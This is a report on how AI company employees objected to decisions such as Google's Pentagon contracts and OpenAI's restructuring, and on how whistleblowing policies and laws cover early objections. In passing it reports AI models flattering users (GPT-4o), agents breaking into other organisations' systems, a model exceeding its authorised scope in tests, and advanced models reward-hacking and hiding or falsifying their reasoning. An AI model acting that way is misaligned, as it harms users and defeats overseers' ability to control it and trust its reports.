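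Within days of Coxon's resignation, employees were urging executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rival companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Coxon may have affected the timing of these statements, but he probably wasn't their main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and their executives had been discussing the risks for years.

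Leaving also meant that Coxon could criticise Anthropic's next large decision only after someone told him about it. Hubinger and Marks, who publicly agreed with him while still employees, could object internally before the company made that decision.

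## AI company cases where objections came before the decision was final

Google employees protested against military contracts in 2018 and 2026, both times while the company could still say no. They succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2026, so timing alone can't explain the results. Comparing these protests with other early objections helps narrow down what else mattered. These cases can't show how often early objections succeed, because many successful ones never become public.

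| Subject | When insiders could know | First objection on record | When the decision settled | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's renewal of Project Maven | Project staff in 2017, most others in early 2018 | Early 2018 | June 2018 | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google's censored search engine for China | August 2018 for most staff | August 2018 | It never launched | Google had ended the project by July 2019 |
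| Google's classified Pentagon agreement | February 2026, from press reports | February 2026 | 27 April 2026 | Several resignations, but no known change of terms |
| OpenAI's restructuring | By December 2024 | April 2025 | October 2025 | The nonprofit kept formal control |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | During testing | Before release in April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its release process |
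| xAI's image tools | Unknown | Undated internal warnings | Unknown | Criminal investigations in several countries |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | During internal tests | None known | September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Releasing or training stronger models | Unknown | By November 2026 | Still open in late November 2026 | Unknown |

### Google in 2018

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Most Google employees found out early the next year, too late to prevent the contract, but it was due to expire in 2019 and Google had not yet renewed it. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. The same month it published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure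 people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Maven was small by Google's standards, reportedly about $9 million, although managers hoped it would lead to more.

*At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) describes a failed protest at Clarifai, a New York AI company, against the same programme. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan wrote to Clarifai's chief executive on behalf of a group of employees, asking whether their work would go into weapons and whether he would commit to a set of ethical measures. He later told a meeting that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and she quit the next day. She had asked the right person a clear question and got a clear answer, but her group apparently had no way to make him reconsider.

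Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, was still in development when most employees learned of it from the news site The Intercept in August 2018. About 1,400 of them signed an internal letter that month. Google never launched Dragonfly, and one of its executives told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

Politicians and human rights groups objected to Dragonfly, as did employees. The Intercept reported that an internal dispute over data hurt the project most. Google's privacy team complained that the project had bypassed its review, and Dragonfly's engineers then lost access to search data they had been using. If that account is right, a few people with authority over data may have had more effect than the 1,400 employees who signed in protest.

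### Google in 2026

Google's 2018 limits on military work lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He later insisted that the principles hadn't changed, and Google apparently now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Employees who object to a weapons or surveillance project can no longer point to a rule against it and instead have to win an argument about its benefits and harms.

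A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to keep Google from agreeing. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives dates for most of what he did. On 26 February he argued against such a deal in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted to his post with a heart. He contacted them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

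Turner thought Google would care about losing Dean, who helps lead the work on its Gemini models, but not about a hundred ordinary research engineers resigning. Several senior employees indicated that they would take a stand if Dean did. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner guesses from the weak final terms of Google's own deal that Dean never threatened to leave over it. Dean may have argued harder in private than Turner knows. If the guess is right, Google had several people with a threshold of one in Granovetter's terms, meaning they would act once one other person had, but nobody willing to act first.

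Turner also offered an alternative, a 25-page proposal that he used vacation days to write. It included contract language and a plan for a seven-person review body, with two members from Google's cloud division. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but AI staff would learn of any such decision in a yearly report. The proposal resembled the dissent procedures at NASA and the nuclear regulator, which also slow decisions but leave them to the people in charge.

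Throughout March, managers assured Turner that Google wouldn't accept such terms. He sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Some of their subordinates liked it but warned Turner that an answer would take months. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the senior staff never gave him one.

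On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They said harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge" (Financial Express, *'We call on you, Sundar'*, 2026). Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Turner heard about it in a Signal chat at 11:45 that night. The agreement says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that, according to experts, this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

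#### Less leverage than in 2018

Organising had become harder. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never told them it was negotiating. About 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter by early May, when Google's parent company had around 190,000 employees, compared with about 80,000 at the start of 2018. The share who signed therefore fell from roughly 5% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2026.

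Refusing had also become more dangerous for Google. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, so Google would have been nearly alone in refusing. Its executives may also have believed in the deal. They told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military, and Hassabis argues that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

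The protests had some effect. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the employees' support for Anthropic had added to their worries. Turner thinks his campaign may have contributed to it. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks can still stop some projects.

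On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements on classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. Turner left in June, and Dean left by early August without publicly linking his departure to the deal. In October the BBC reported more resignations at DeepMind over military work, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

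### OpenAI's restructuring

Former OpenAI employees who objected to a change in the company's structure could appeal to officials with the power to stop it. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled a for-profit company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control and receive shares instead.

On 23 April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published a letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's restructuring plan. OpenAI needed approval from both (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories argued that giving up control would threaten the nonprofit's legal purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit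 would become stronger and that the new structure would resemble Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers pointed out that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked at Anthropic.

Twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it would drop its cap on investors' returns. Both attorneys general let the revised plan proceed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the power to halt a release.

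The signatories got their main request, but their letter was probably a minor cause. OpenAI's chair credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general, whose offices had been looking into the plan for months. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned California's attorney general about two weeks before the letter. Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and twelve former employees had asked the judge to consider their views. The letter may have helped by giving officials arguments from people who had worked at OpenAI under its original promises.

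OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. The deadline helped the objectors, because a long dispute with two officials whose approval OpenAI needed would have put part of that money at risk. Deadlines usually hurt objectors, because people agree to things in order to meet them.

The former employees only partly succeeded. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and at first largely the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. A nonprofit with the legal right to replace a company's directors may be unlikely to use it if those directors also sit on its own board.

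### Timely warnings that didn't work

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that before the release some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests had shown good results, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it and called the release the wrong decision.

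Overruling the testers wasn't obviously foolish. They had only a hunch to set against the numbers cited by those who favoured release, and a company that stopped every update that felt odd to somebody would release very little. Still, delaying the update for a few days to work out what felt odd would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing it from ChatGPT's users.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These changes give testers' impressions more weight and make them easier to check, but they don't specify how many testers have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to stop a launch.

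According to AIWI's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, xAI's safety staff repeatedly warned managers about sexual images, but their team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while Elon Musk was pushing a measure of how many seconds users stayed active. Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly complied with about 90% of requests to undress people in pictures.

In an earlier public warning, more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider in September 2025 that users were asking Grok for sexual material involving children and that it had produced some. Other companies had filed 67,000 AI-related reports with the American clearinghouse for such material in 2024, while xAI had filed none. About three months after the workers spoke out, a wave of sexual deepfakes made with Grok led to criminal investigations and regulatory action in several countries.

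French police raided xAI's offices days after the Post's story appeared in February 2026. AIWI lists the raid among the story's consequences, but the police could hardly have organised it that quickly. The police had powers that a safety team of two or three people lacked, but they used them only after the harm had occurred.

### A failed test stops a release

In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised during internal tests.

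There is no public sign that an employee had to argue for this. If OpenAI set the requirement before running the tests, it worked as a tripwire. But executives still had to act on the result, and they did so while OpenAI faced intense scrutiny over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Under less scrutiny, they might have relaxed the requirement or decided that the failures were minor.

### Asking for brakes before using them

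Some employees have tried to act before there was any particular decision to oppose. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (reproduced in full in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development.

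The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow AI down yet, although Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described them as urging the government to do so. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option later. It is far easier to agree on how to verify a slowdown before anyone knows which company would lose most from it.

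The request was modest, and senior people signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. According to one count from the day it appeared, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind.

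With so much support from executives, the statement was hardly dissent within Anthropic or OpenAI. Employees and executives were asking a government for help because each company feared that slowing down alone would let rivals overtake it. The statement set no deadline for the tools and no other way to tell if they were late. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started another AI company, hoped that companies would begin designing the tools without waiting for the government. By November, Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Sam Altman had publicly praised the proposal.

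Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced another group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". The Irish Times reports that Mishkin acknowledged some people might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stay to ask how to use their leverage.

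Turner's experience suggests why a standing group could help. He had to find sympathetic colleagues one at a time, by noting who had reacted to his post, while the company was already negotiating. A group that already had members at several companies could tell each of them how many others were willing to act. It would still need a specific demand, and in a negotiation like Google's it might not learn of a deal until the company had signed it. The coalition is too new to have much of a track record.

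### The November debates at Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, employees at both companies were arguing over unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models, which were proving difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

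They are concerned partly because tests are becoming less informative. Models learn partly by earning rewards for completing tasks, and as they become more capable, they get better at earning those rewards by cheating. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. A release standard like the one that seems to have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra works only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

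These objections come before a model's release but after its training. A model can still be dangerous if it is kept inside the company. Unreleased OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and researchers warn that even internal testing carries risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Release conditions don't cover internal use, so employees worried about it would need a condition that applies when training starts or when the first team gets access.

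An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. Some employees doubted such assurances and feared that executives would put profits first. No outcome was public when the story appeared on 24 November, and the sources didn't specify which decisions were still open or when they would be made.

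### What the objectors could hold back

The cases differ in who could stop the plan, how much pressure employees could apply and whether anyone had written down a standard beforehand.

| Case | Power to block | Outside decision-maker | Collective leverage | Written criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | None | None | Strong | None until after the protest |
| Dragonfly | Privacy staff, over data | None, though politicians applied pressure | Considerable | Google's privacy review |
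| Google's 2026 agreement | None | None | Weak | Google had removed it in 2025 |
| OpenAI's restructuring | None of their own | Two attorneys general | Little, as former employees | The nonprofit's legal purpose |
| GPT-4o update | None | None | None used | None for sycophancy |
| xAI's image tools | None known | None before release | Weak | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Executives | None known | Not needed | Staying within authorised scope |
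| November 2026 debates | Unclear | None known | Untested | New requirements at OpenAI |

In the cases where objectors got at least part of what they wanted, someone could withhold something the company needed. Google's engineers could withhold their labour in 2018, the privacy team could restrict data, and the attorneys general could refuse approval. The GPT-4o testers, the xAI safety staff and Turner could only argue their case. Some of their arguments were good, and OpenAI, at least, later agreed with its testers.

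The evidence for this pattern is partly circular. We describe Google's employees as powerful in 2018 largely because they won, and if Google had renewed the Maven contract, the same petition might look weak. OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence, because the attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit long before anyone knew the outcome. But it is a single case, and they might have demanded the same terms without hearing from any former employee.

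Written standards seem to help most when the company can't change them alone. OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal purpose that two states could enforce. Google had published a promise not to build weapons, which it was able to delete on its own in February 2025. Employees who wanted to keep that limit had a better opportunity then than in April 2026, because Google could have kept the promise without having to refuse the Pentagon anything at the time.

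## Company policies and laws: at what stage they protect an objection

Most whistleblowing policies and laws protect someone who reports that the company has broken a rule, and some also protect someone who reports that it is about to. Few protect someone who objects when the company lawfully changes the rule itself. For example, Google broke no rule when it deleted its promise not to build weapons in February 2025, so an employee who objected had no breach to report.

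### Anthropic's channel for breaches

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it revised the reporting policy in February 2026. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the reporting policy doesn't cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it hadn't published.

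Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, adopted on 8 July 2026, staff can report potential noncompliance anonymously or by name. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it couldn't substantiate.

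The February revision also let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking doesn't by itself start an investigation. This should make it easier to mention a hunch, but an employee who wants an investigation has to file a report.

#### Why a change to the RSP isn't a breach

Under the RSP's procedure for changing it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must then publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If Anthropic follows these steps, it can remove even the RSP's most important commitment and still comply with the policy. Karnofsky similarly wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. An employee could report a breach if the board never approved the change, but not because she thought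 the board was wrong to approve it.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit in the first RSP. It said that the delay had allowed better evaluations and posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months, to avoid rushed work. An employee could arguably have called the three-day delay noncompliance. She couldn't have said the same of the new limit, even though the objection that six months was too long may have been more important.

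When a company turns a commitment into a goal, employees have fewer breaches to report. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself says missing the safety goals introduced in version 3.0 would "reflect poorly" on the company. But an employee who reports a missed goal probably isn't reporting a breach, unless Anthropic also fails to disclose that it missed the goal.

#### Anthropic's other channels

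An employee who opposes a change to the RSP would do better to use Anthropic's general forum for suggesting safety improvements than its anonymous channel for RSP violations, since "keep the eight-week rule" is a safety suggestion. Anthropic lists both channels on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, along with an emergency system for harmful uses of its products. However, Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to answer suggestions or say who has to read them.

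Anthropic also asks for internal comments on its Risk Reports, which explain whether it thinks the risks of its models are justified. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve a report, and later to the board and the trust. An employee could use them to argue, before the board decides, that a planned rule change would make a model more dangerous. But Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months, so the next one might come after the board has changed the rule.

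She could also write directly to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He can withdraw a proposal, but he may have written it himself.

### OpenAI's wider policy

OpenAI used to have a similar limit. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered AI safety concerns only where someone had violated a law or a company policy. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, added a separate category for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include insufficient safeguards and gaps in the process for launching a product.

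The new category also covers decisions that are still open. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people "are making or have made" the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, a safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can also conclude that the right people are already handling it.

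OpenAI promises less of a response to safety concerns than to reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for safety concerns. OpenAI promises only to tell anonymous reporters when the review has finished, and it says the review is not a formal investigation. An engineer therefore has the right to object early to shorter testing, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer before it signs a contract.

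AIWI, which had given OpenAI comments on its previous policy for raising concerns, called the new one the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI also found that the new policy offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. It warned that company policies usually don't create rights that an employee can enforce in court.

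OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who raise either kind of concern in good faith. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and an objector who gets a poor review may struggle to prove that the feedback was dishonest. Bad performance reviews were the most common complaint among dissenters at the US nuclear regulator.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

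By late January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists all three among the companies that publish policies on the risks of their most capable models. Outsiders can therefore read many of these companies' safety rules but can't properly check what happens to an employee who warns that someone is about to break one.

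Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Google an average score of 4.9, slightly above OpenAI and Anthropic. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protects and 10 for information about outside reporting, but only 2 for how easily those people could find the policy. Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The scores predate the 2026 revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they don't establish whether Google, Meta or xAI accepts objections to a lawful plan.

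### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has forbidden developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, not proof.

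The two grounds apply at different stages. A plan can already pose a danger, so an employee could report it under the first ground before anyone carries it out. But the risk must be one that could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The second ground refers to a violation in the past tense, so it may not protect someone who reports a violation before it happens. An older California law offers some protection at that stage, because it covers employees who refuse to take part in something that would violate a statute.

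The new protection covers only the few employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs safety tests probably qualifies, but a product manager's deputy who reads a memo about shorter testing probably doesn't. Transformer notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose.

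Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. According to AIWI, the law requires monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, although the company may provide them anyway. The policy doesn't restrict who can use the anonymous channel, so the channel is open to more people than the law requires.

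SB 53 regulates changes of policy mainly after they happen. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. After making a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Employees outside the drafting group might not see the reasons until a month after the change.

The framework SB 53 requires may also be a different document from the one employees care about. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy. An employee who reports a breach of the RSP alone may therefore not be reporting a violation of SB 53.

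### Europe and US federal law

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions about breaches of many EU laws that have occurred or are "very likely to occur", or about attempts to conceal them. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees, among others. An employer has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it.

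Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. An employee who learns that a release will go ahead without a legally required evaluation can report this before the release. The directive doesn't cover a broken voluntary promise unless breaking it also breaks the law. Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it. She may still be able to send information to the European authorities, which opened a secure reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025.

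#### Sarbanes-Oxley and a stock market listing

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or violations of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a Labor Department review board decided that the Act can also protect employees who report a violation that hasn't happened yet, if they reasonably believe it is likely. Some courts have been stricter, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

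A stock market listing matters for Anthropic because it brings employees under this protection and because a listed company tells investors much more about how it works. Suppose the invented company tells investors that outside testers examine every model for eight weeks. If an engineer learns that it plans to skip the testers while still telling investors that they examine every model, she may have a securities complaint before the release. But if the company drops the testing rule and tells investors so, it probably hasn't misled anyone.

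A stock market listing could also delay objections. Listed companies limit access to plans that could move their share price, because employees who know about them might trade on the information. Fewer employees might then see a major contract before the company signs it.

Another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, gives little help to someone who objects early. As AIWI explains, the Supreme Court has held that the Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't protect an engineer who tells only her manager.

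#### A proposed law, and a rule for civil servants

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI employees across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it had not become law by late January 2026, according to AIWI. The bill as introduced would protect reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that much depends on how such a law defines risk. A law built around public health might cover some catastrophes but miss dangers such as AI persuasion.

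The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers US federal employees, deals directly with policy disagreements. It generally doesn't protect statements about policy decisions that are lawfully within an official's discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that her disclosure is evidence of a legal violation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

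By that standard, an engineer who thinks four weeks of testing is too short would be unprotected, but she might be protected if she had results suggesting that four weeks would miss a particular dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's policy is broader because it covers concerns about harm that don't identify a specific danger. But it also states that disagreeing with a well-debated decision doesn't by itself mean something has gone wrong.

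### Who gets protection, and when

| Document | Who it covers | Which concerns | At what stage | To whom | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP noncompliance policy | Anthropic staff | Potential breaches of the RSP | After a breach, and probably before a likely one | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | Prompt investigation, with quarterly updates to the board |
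| OpenAI's policy: misconduct | Employees, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Violations of law or company policy | Mainly after a possible breach | Manager, compliance, HR, legal or hotline | Acknowledgement in two business days, normally an update within 30 days |
| OpenAI's policy: AI safety | The same people | Any good-faith concern about harm | Any stage, including before a decision | Ordinary discussion, then compliance or hotline | Notice to anonymous reporters when the review ends |
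| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the Act | Danger at any stage, violations once they happen | A superior, a covered colleague able to act, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Monthly updates through the internal channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of listed EU laws | After a breach, or when one is very likely | Employer or public authority, and the public in limited cases | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback within three months |
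| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies, and some contractors' staff | Shareholder fraud and securities violations | After a violation and, on the broader reading, when one is likely | Supervisor, federal agency or Congress | None under the anti-retaliation rule |

None of these replies has to arrive before the company makes its decision. In the earlier example, the memo proposing shorter testing circulates on 1 March, and on 5 April the company promises a customer a date. If the engineer reports her concern on 8 March, a 30-day update would be due on 7 April and a monthly one on about 8 April. Feedback under the European directive could take until mid-June. All three could be on time and still arrive after the company has made its promise.

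### Three tests of the documents

Some of the differences aren't visible in the table, so suppose the invented company has a published rule that outside testers must examine every model before release. In the first case, it released a model last month without giving it to the testers. In the second, according to an email, it will release next month's model without giving it to them. In the third, someone has written a memo asking the board to delete the rule.

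| Document | Skipped test | Plan to skip a test | Plan to delete the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy like Anthropic's | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered if the company follows its amendment procedure |
| A policy like OpenAI's | Covered | Covered as a safety concern | Covered as a safety concern, without a formal investigation |
| SB 53 | Covered if the rule is in the framework that the law requires | Clearly covered only if the plan poses a catastrophic danger | Covered only if the plan poses a catastrophic danger |
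| EU directive | Covered if skipping the test broke EU law | Covered if it is very likely to break EU law | Covered only if the change would very likely lead to a breach |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Covered if the company misled investors about testing | Possibly covered if it is about to mislead them | Rarely covered |

#### A skipped test

This is the easiest case because the engineer can compare the rule with what happened. She still has to check which document contains the rule. If it appears only in a voluntary policy, she can report the violation through the company's own channel, but SB 53 may not protect her unless skipping the test also created a catastrophic danger. Under OpenAI's policy, the violation counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. If the testing team forgot to run the test, she could raise it as a safety concern.

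#### A plan to skip a test

A report is most useful before a breach, while the company can still run the test. Anthropic promises to investigate "potential noncompliance", which could mean a breach that may have happened or one that may be about to happen. The natural reading includes both, and the policy could remove the doubt by saying so.

The engineer may also be unsure whether the email describes a final decision. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that four companies said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. So if she works at one of them and turns out to have misunderstood the plan, she shouldn't lose her protection. The theory section gave the penalty for being wrong as a reason to wait, and this protection reduces that penalty.

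#### A plan to delete the rule

Among these documents, only OpenAI's policy clearly covers an ordinary objection to the memo. Under the others, the engineer has to present her disagreement as a report of danger or a likely violation. For example, writing that the testers found a serious flaw in each of the last three models that the company's own tests had missed is much stronger than writing that she thinks the change is a mistake.

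But requiring evidence of a specific danger gives her another reason to wait. The law would protect her better once she had results from a model tested under the new rule. By then, the company would already have deleted the old rule.

If she objects anyway, she has no promise that her managers won't punish her for it and no right to an answer, though many managers welcome an argument about a draft.

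### Why companies keep the scope narrow

Companies worry about trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing company secrets. It forbids revealing secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology for US national security. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The concern is reasonable for disclosures to the public. A safety report could describe how to get around a model's safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from details of how a company trains its models.

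Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to limit internal reports than outside ones, because an engineer who sends an objection to her chief executive reveals nothing outside the company. Even outside reports have some protection. A 2016 federal law covers people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, and a regulator can examine a test result without publishing it. But the law doesn't protect someone who reports a plan she thinks is lawful but dangerous, so the trade-secret problem is hardest in the cases where an early warning could help most.

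Transformer reports that executives also fear broad protection would make a company unmanageable. If every objection to a product plan started a formal investigation, managers would spend their time on investigations, and an employee facing dismissal for poor work might file an objection to protect herself. A narrow policy lets investigators concentrate on cases where they can check someone's conduct against a rule.

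OpenAI's policy provides a formal investigation for misconduct and a lighter review for safety concerns, which suggests that a company could add a right to a short written answer without adding an investigation. It could also protect people from punishment for objecting while still dismissing them for poor work. The non-concurrence process at the US nuclear regulator is much more demanding than a short written answer, and staff there rarely use it. An AI company might get more objections, especially during a dispute over military work, but it could answer similar ones together.

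Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, also argues that good internal channels let companies find problems early and make employees aware that they have an alternative to regulators and the press. An employee whose objection the company rejects may still take it outside, but she will at least know why the company disagreed.

### Noticing that a rule has changed

Employees may not reread a long policy each time their company edits it, so they can miss a change they would have objected to. Anthropic keeps a public log of versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with a summary of each change. For some versions, it also links to a redline, a copy with every change marked.

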